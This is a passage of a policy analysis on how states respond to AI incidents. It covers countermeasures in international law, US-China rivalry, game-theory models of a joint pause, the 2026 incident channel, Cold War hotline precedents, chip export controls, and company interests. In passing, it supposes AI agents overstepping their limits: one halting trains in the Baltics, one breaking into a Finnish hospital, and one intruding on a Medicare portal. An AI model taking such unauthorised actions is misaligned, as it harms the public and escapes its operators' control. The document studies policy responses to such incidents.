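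The United States would probably answer that the duty doesn't bind it here. Governments disagree about whether the Corfu Channel rule is legally binding for computer networks. In 2015, a UN group of experts that included Americans agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but it called this a voluntary norm. Any injury involving the aggregate statistics in the Medicare portal might also be too minor for a tribunal to count.

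#### Retorsion and countermeasures

Much of what a coalition might do is legal even if the host state has broken no rule. Unfriendly but lawful acts, known as retorsion, include cancelling a visit, ending voluntary aid or declining to sign a new contract. Trade agreements limit these options, since a country that has promised equal access to American service companies can't shut one out unless it can rely on an exception for security or public order.

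A countermeasure goes further. It breaks an obligation to another state in order to make that state stop its own breach or repair the damage. Suppose a tribunal had found that the United States failed in its duty to prevent an attack on Australian hospitals. Australia could then suspend some of its trade promises until the American government required better containment. The articles on state responsibility attach several conditions:

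- The target has to be the state that broke the rule, though its firms may feel the effects.
- The injured state must first call on it to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It has to end once the other state complies.

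A country that takes countermeasures has itself broken the law if a court later finds that there was no prior breach. The same applies to American retaliation. A lawful EU fine doesn't breach any obligation to the United States, so it can't justify tariffs above the limits Washington has accepted at the World Trade Organization. The American government would argue that the fine discriminates against its firms. If it lost, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the tariffs could stay in place.

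The law is most unsettled on joint action. If the rail agent stopped trains in Latvia and Lithuania but not in Estonia, the first two could each claim an injury. The articles deliberately left open whether Estonia could break its own obligations to the United States on their behalf. In 2019, Estonia said that states may take collective countermeasures in support of the victim of a cyber operation, while France said that the law doesn't allow them. A coalition that wanted to avoid this legal risk would leave countermeasures to the injured countries, and its other members would use only retorsion and penalties under their own laws.

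## How rivalry between great powers shapes refusals

American threats over fines have mostly targeted allies, but American officials talk much more about China when they explain why they reject a pause in AI development or a global regulator. In September 2026, according to MeriTalk, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins in AI wins altogether, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

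### Why a holder might refuse

The simplest argument for refusing a pause is that it would hand the lead to a rival. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said American labs must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. If the American lead is about six and a half months, a 20-day pause that China ignored would use up about a tenth of it, while a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone and fairly weak against a short one. It doesn't apply to a shared warning, because a warning doesn't slow anyone's training.

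Inspection could expose secrets, though this is an analyst's inference, since American officials don't appear to have made the point publicly about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thinks an incident channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But much of what a victim needs isn't very secret. For example, the credentials and server name that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack reveal nothing about how to train a model.

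Verifying a pause is more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know what each large cluster is computing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

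Michael Kratsios of the White House fears that international rules will outlast the emergency. He told the Security Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structures", FinanzNachrichten reports. The Council's trade sanctions on Iraq are a precedent for this worry. The Council imposed them in August 1990 without an end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Most of the sanctions stayed in force until 2003, although several members had wanted to end them years earlier. If the Council ordered a pause without an end date, China could veto the restart. An expiry date would solve this, because the United States could then veto any extension.

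A government may also refuse because it expects its rival to cheat. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or copying American models, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). The accusation doesn't show that China would break a promise to pause, so the link to a pause is again an inference. Still, a government that has failed to stop the smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips has reason to doubt its ability to verify a pause. Outsiders can often find a large data centre from its power supply and cooling, but they can't see whether it is training a forbidden model or ranking videos. A short pause limits the damage, since a secret training run during a 20-day pause gains 20 days.

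Kratsios argues that domestic law is enough. According to MeriTalk, he said his government had already worked with developers on testing, set up clearinghouses for software flaws and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. The June order to Anthropic showed how fast American law can work when American officials are worried, but that law offers less to a foreign victim, who has no say in when officials use it. Triolo also points out that each government would need its own rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before it could reliably warn the other. Domestic law is therefore necessary for cooperation but can't replace it.

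### China's case against technological monopoly

At the Security Council in September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked technological monopoly and objected to countries pressing others to use their technology instead of China's, according to FinanzNachrichten. He argued that such pressure would produce incompatible technical standards, which would endanger everyone's security.

The complaint about dependence has some merit. In June, an American order cut off foreign customers' access to two of Anthropic's models overnight. The argument that incompatible systems reduce security is weaker. If hospitals everywhere run on the same model, a single flaw can affect all of them, while two separate systems are less likely to fail together.

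Fu proposes open-source technology as a remedy for monopoly. This also suits China's interests, because many Chinese developers already publish their model weights. But nobody can recall published weights, so reducing monopoly this way would leave fewer ways to respond to some incidents.

It is unclear whether China would accept the same measures on its own models. Sputnik reports that its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. Those rules would bind China too, but the commentary doesn't commit the government to accepting them.

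China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Rules from the same year require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid anyone from passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If an agent from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, broke into a Finnish hospital, Finnish police would need Beijing's permission to see the logs, much as they would depend on Washington if the agent were OpenAI's.

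China would probably accept mutual notification, since it has already agreed to a channel for it. It seems much less likely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. China has declined to join nuclear arms limits with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so it could make the same argument about a pause and say that the United States, with 72%, should stop first.

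### A two-player example

Suppose an incident reveals a flaw that both American and Chinese models may have. Each government has to decide whether to join a pause while developers look for it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two countries, with the American number first.

| | China joins | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States refuses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

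If China joins a coordinated response, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by joining and 4 by refusing. If China refuses, the United States gets 0 by joining and 1 by refusing. Refusing is better either way, and China is in the same position, so both refuse and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had joined. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise doesn't help, because each government would do better by breaking it. Knowing what the other will do doesn't help either.

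Now suppose that continuing alone is less attractive because a second accident would hurt both countries, wherever it started. The payoff for refusing alone falls from 4 to 2:

| | China joins | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States refuses | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China joins, the United States now prefers to join as well, because 3 is more than 2. If China refuses, the United States still prefers to refuse. Both joining is stable, and so is both refusing. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that China joins, the United States can expect:

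- 3*p* from joining
- 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from refusing

Joining is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. Reliable communication can raise *p*, so it is much more useful in the second game than in the first.

Governments can also disagree about which game they are playing. Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could cause a disaster. A government with that view expects the payoff of 4 in the first table and refuses, while a government that fears a shared disaster expects the payoff of 2.

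Repetition can rescue the first game. Suppose there will probably be more incidents, and each side will join as long as the other has always joined. Refusing once gains a point now (4 instead of 3) but costs two points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If δ is the probability of another round, joining is worth it when:

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. But a government that expects the winner of the race to take everything may see no later rounds worth waiting for. Trump's description of the race therefore makes cooperation harder even if the payoffs in each round stay the same.

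#### When one side is far ahead

A large lead can make cooperation easier. In the second game, the United States gets 0 if it pauses alone, because China may overtake it. With a large lead, it could pause alone without losing first place, so that outcome might be worth 1.5 to it. It would then join a pause whether or not China did. China, expecting that, would join too, because it would get 3 by joining and 2 by refusing.

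The lead can also have the opposite effect. If the United States believes it is about to win, refusing alone may again be worth 4 to it. It then refuses no matter what China does, and China refuses because it doesn't want to pause alone.

The country that is behind has its own reason to hesitate, because a joint pause would keep it in second place. If China's payoff from a joint pause is only 1.5, it prefers to refuse and catch up. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up once an international agency controlled all atomic energy. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons. It rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later.

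Analysts differ on how America's current lead in AI affects cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The two views are compatible, because America can hold talks without losing its lead but might lose it by pausing development.

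### The channel and dialogue of September 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and places the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it AI and places the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China kept using its own.

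The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. These positions are compatible if the channel only carries warnings, but they would conflict if one side proposed a pause.

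A near miss may have encouraged the agreement. Huxiu relays a CNN report that an AI chatbot helped an American military analyst wrongly conclude in the spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped them. CNN relied on unnamed sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel.

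The channel would be most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, a question that currently has no clear answer.

*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They also need a threshold for alerts. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources is a likely trigger, while Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Huxiu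 says Beijing doesn't want Washington to decide alone what counts as a serious threat.

#### Did the next exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

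It is less clear whether officials have met again for the promised dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, an opinion article in Caixin still described it as due that month. The leaders have talked, but as of early December no public account appears to confirm that the officials' dialogue took place.

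The US-China dialogue on AI is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry plans to handle the follow-up to those talks through the same trade mechanism. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, officials who would have discussed incident reports may stop meeting. The channel would be safer if technical staff ran it separately from the trade talks.

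### What earlier rivals agreed on

Rivalry didn't prevent Washington and Moscow from agreeing on emergency measures during the Cold War. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between the leaders took many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, usually called the hotline. The Americans used it in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, to explain that their aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship and not joining the fighting. LaRoche has much the same kind of reassurance in mind.

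American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft followed each other closely, sometimes staged mock attacks and occasionally collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres and not to aim guns or missiles at each other in simulated attacks. They also exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. The navies kept up these contacts in the early 1980s, when relations between the governments were very bad.

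These agreements succeeded partly because they required few concessions. In 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the hotline agreement didn't require it to give up any. The naval agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet. These agreements are good evidence that rivals can agree to warn each other about AI incidents, but they give little reason to think rivals would agree to stop training models.

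The United States and China already have military contacts of this kind. One working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and another met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents is progressing slowly and that American officials are divided over it.

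A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI emergency. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement supports this argument, since its yearly meetings gave officers a routine that didn't depend on relations between their leaders.

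### Chip export controls

American limits on chip sales are the clearest case of rivalry in AI policy. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month, the administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

The Trump administration has continued the policy less consistently. Its rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. But Trump had put off tougher limits, and he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

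These controls keep China's share of compute small, which reduces the damage a Chinese refusal can do to a pause. They also make a refusal more likely, because Beijing may suspect that a safety measure is another way of holding it back. China may also ask for chips in exchange for cooperation, like the member in Olson's theory whose consent everyone else needs. The United States has so far avoided that bargain. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept the controls off the September agenda.

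China has more to fear than the United States from an escalation over chips, since Epoch AI estimates it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. This exposure could make China accept a bad deal, but so far it seems to have made Beijing more determined to build its own chips. Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they can buy them with a licence.

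### Does rivalry explain the refusals?

Rivalry with China does not seem to be the main reason for US refusals, because if it were, the United States should find it easier to cooperate with its allies than with China. In the autumn of 2026, it agreed to an incident channel with China but did not join allies such as Britain and Japan in signing the Paris declaration. In February 2025, it also declined to sign the joint statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed.

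Rivalry may explain some refusals of binding rules, because rules made with allies could slow down American firms and leave Chinese ones free. This reason doesn't apply to the Paris declaration, which has no penalties, and it applies poorly to the EU's AI Act, which Chinese firms must also follow if they sell in Europe.

Rivalry best explains why Washington rejects measures that would slow training. Its refusal to join even weak agreements with allies seems to come more from a dislike of international commitments, which it has also shown towards climate and trade bodies.

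#### Domestic politics

Trump opposes strict AI rules at home for much the same reason he opposes them abroad. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that it had some bad elements and needed watching. Since he won't limit American developers through American law, he is unlikely to let an international body limit them.

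Even a US president who wanted a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48 in 1999, after Britain and France had ratified it. Many opponents doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, so the argument about a rival can sway senators even when the president doesn't accept it.

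Domestic politics could also reduce American resistance. In November 2026, after Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. One member's call is weak evidence of what Congress would do. But if American refusals come mainly from the views of one administration, an election could change them even if the rivalry with China stays the same.

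#### The companies' interests

Developers lose revenue during a long pause, and American ones have the most to lose. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. American companies might therefore lobby against any slowdown, and their government might oppose it too.

Some leaders of AI companies have asked for coordination. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

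Other companies were less keen. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control.

The calls for a joint slowdown make sense even if the companies care only about profit. Like the two governments in the example, each developer would be worse off slowing down alone, because it would lose customers, but it might lose very few if its competitors slowed down too. A joint slowdown would also protect the companies already in front. The proposals may still be right, but these motives are a reason to check what the companies have done. So far the firmest promise is to admit evaluators, which doesn't require anyone to stop training.

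Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has openly opposed the export controls. He argues that they push China to develop its own chips and that it would be better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Prospect's *Jensen Huang* points out that this dependence also benefits Nvidia, because software written for its chips is expensive to move to another company's chips. Company interests therefore don't explain the controls well, though they may help explain why Trump keeps loosening them.

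AI developers that want to slow down together may need their government's help. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can break American antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. OpenAI and Anthropic can each pause alone, but they would probably want an official assurance before agreeing to pause together, and the US government could refuse to give one.
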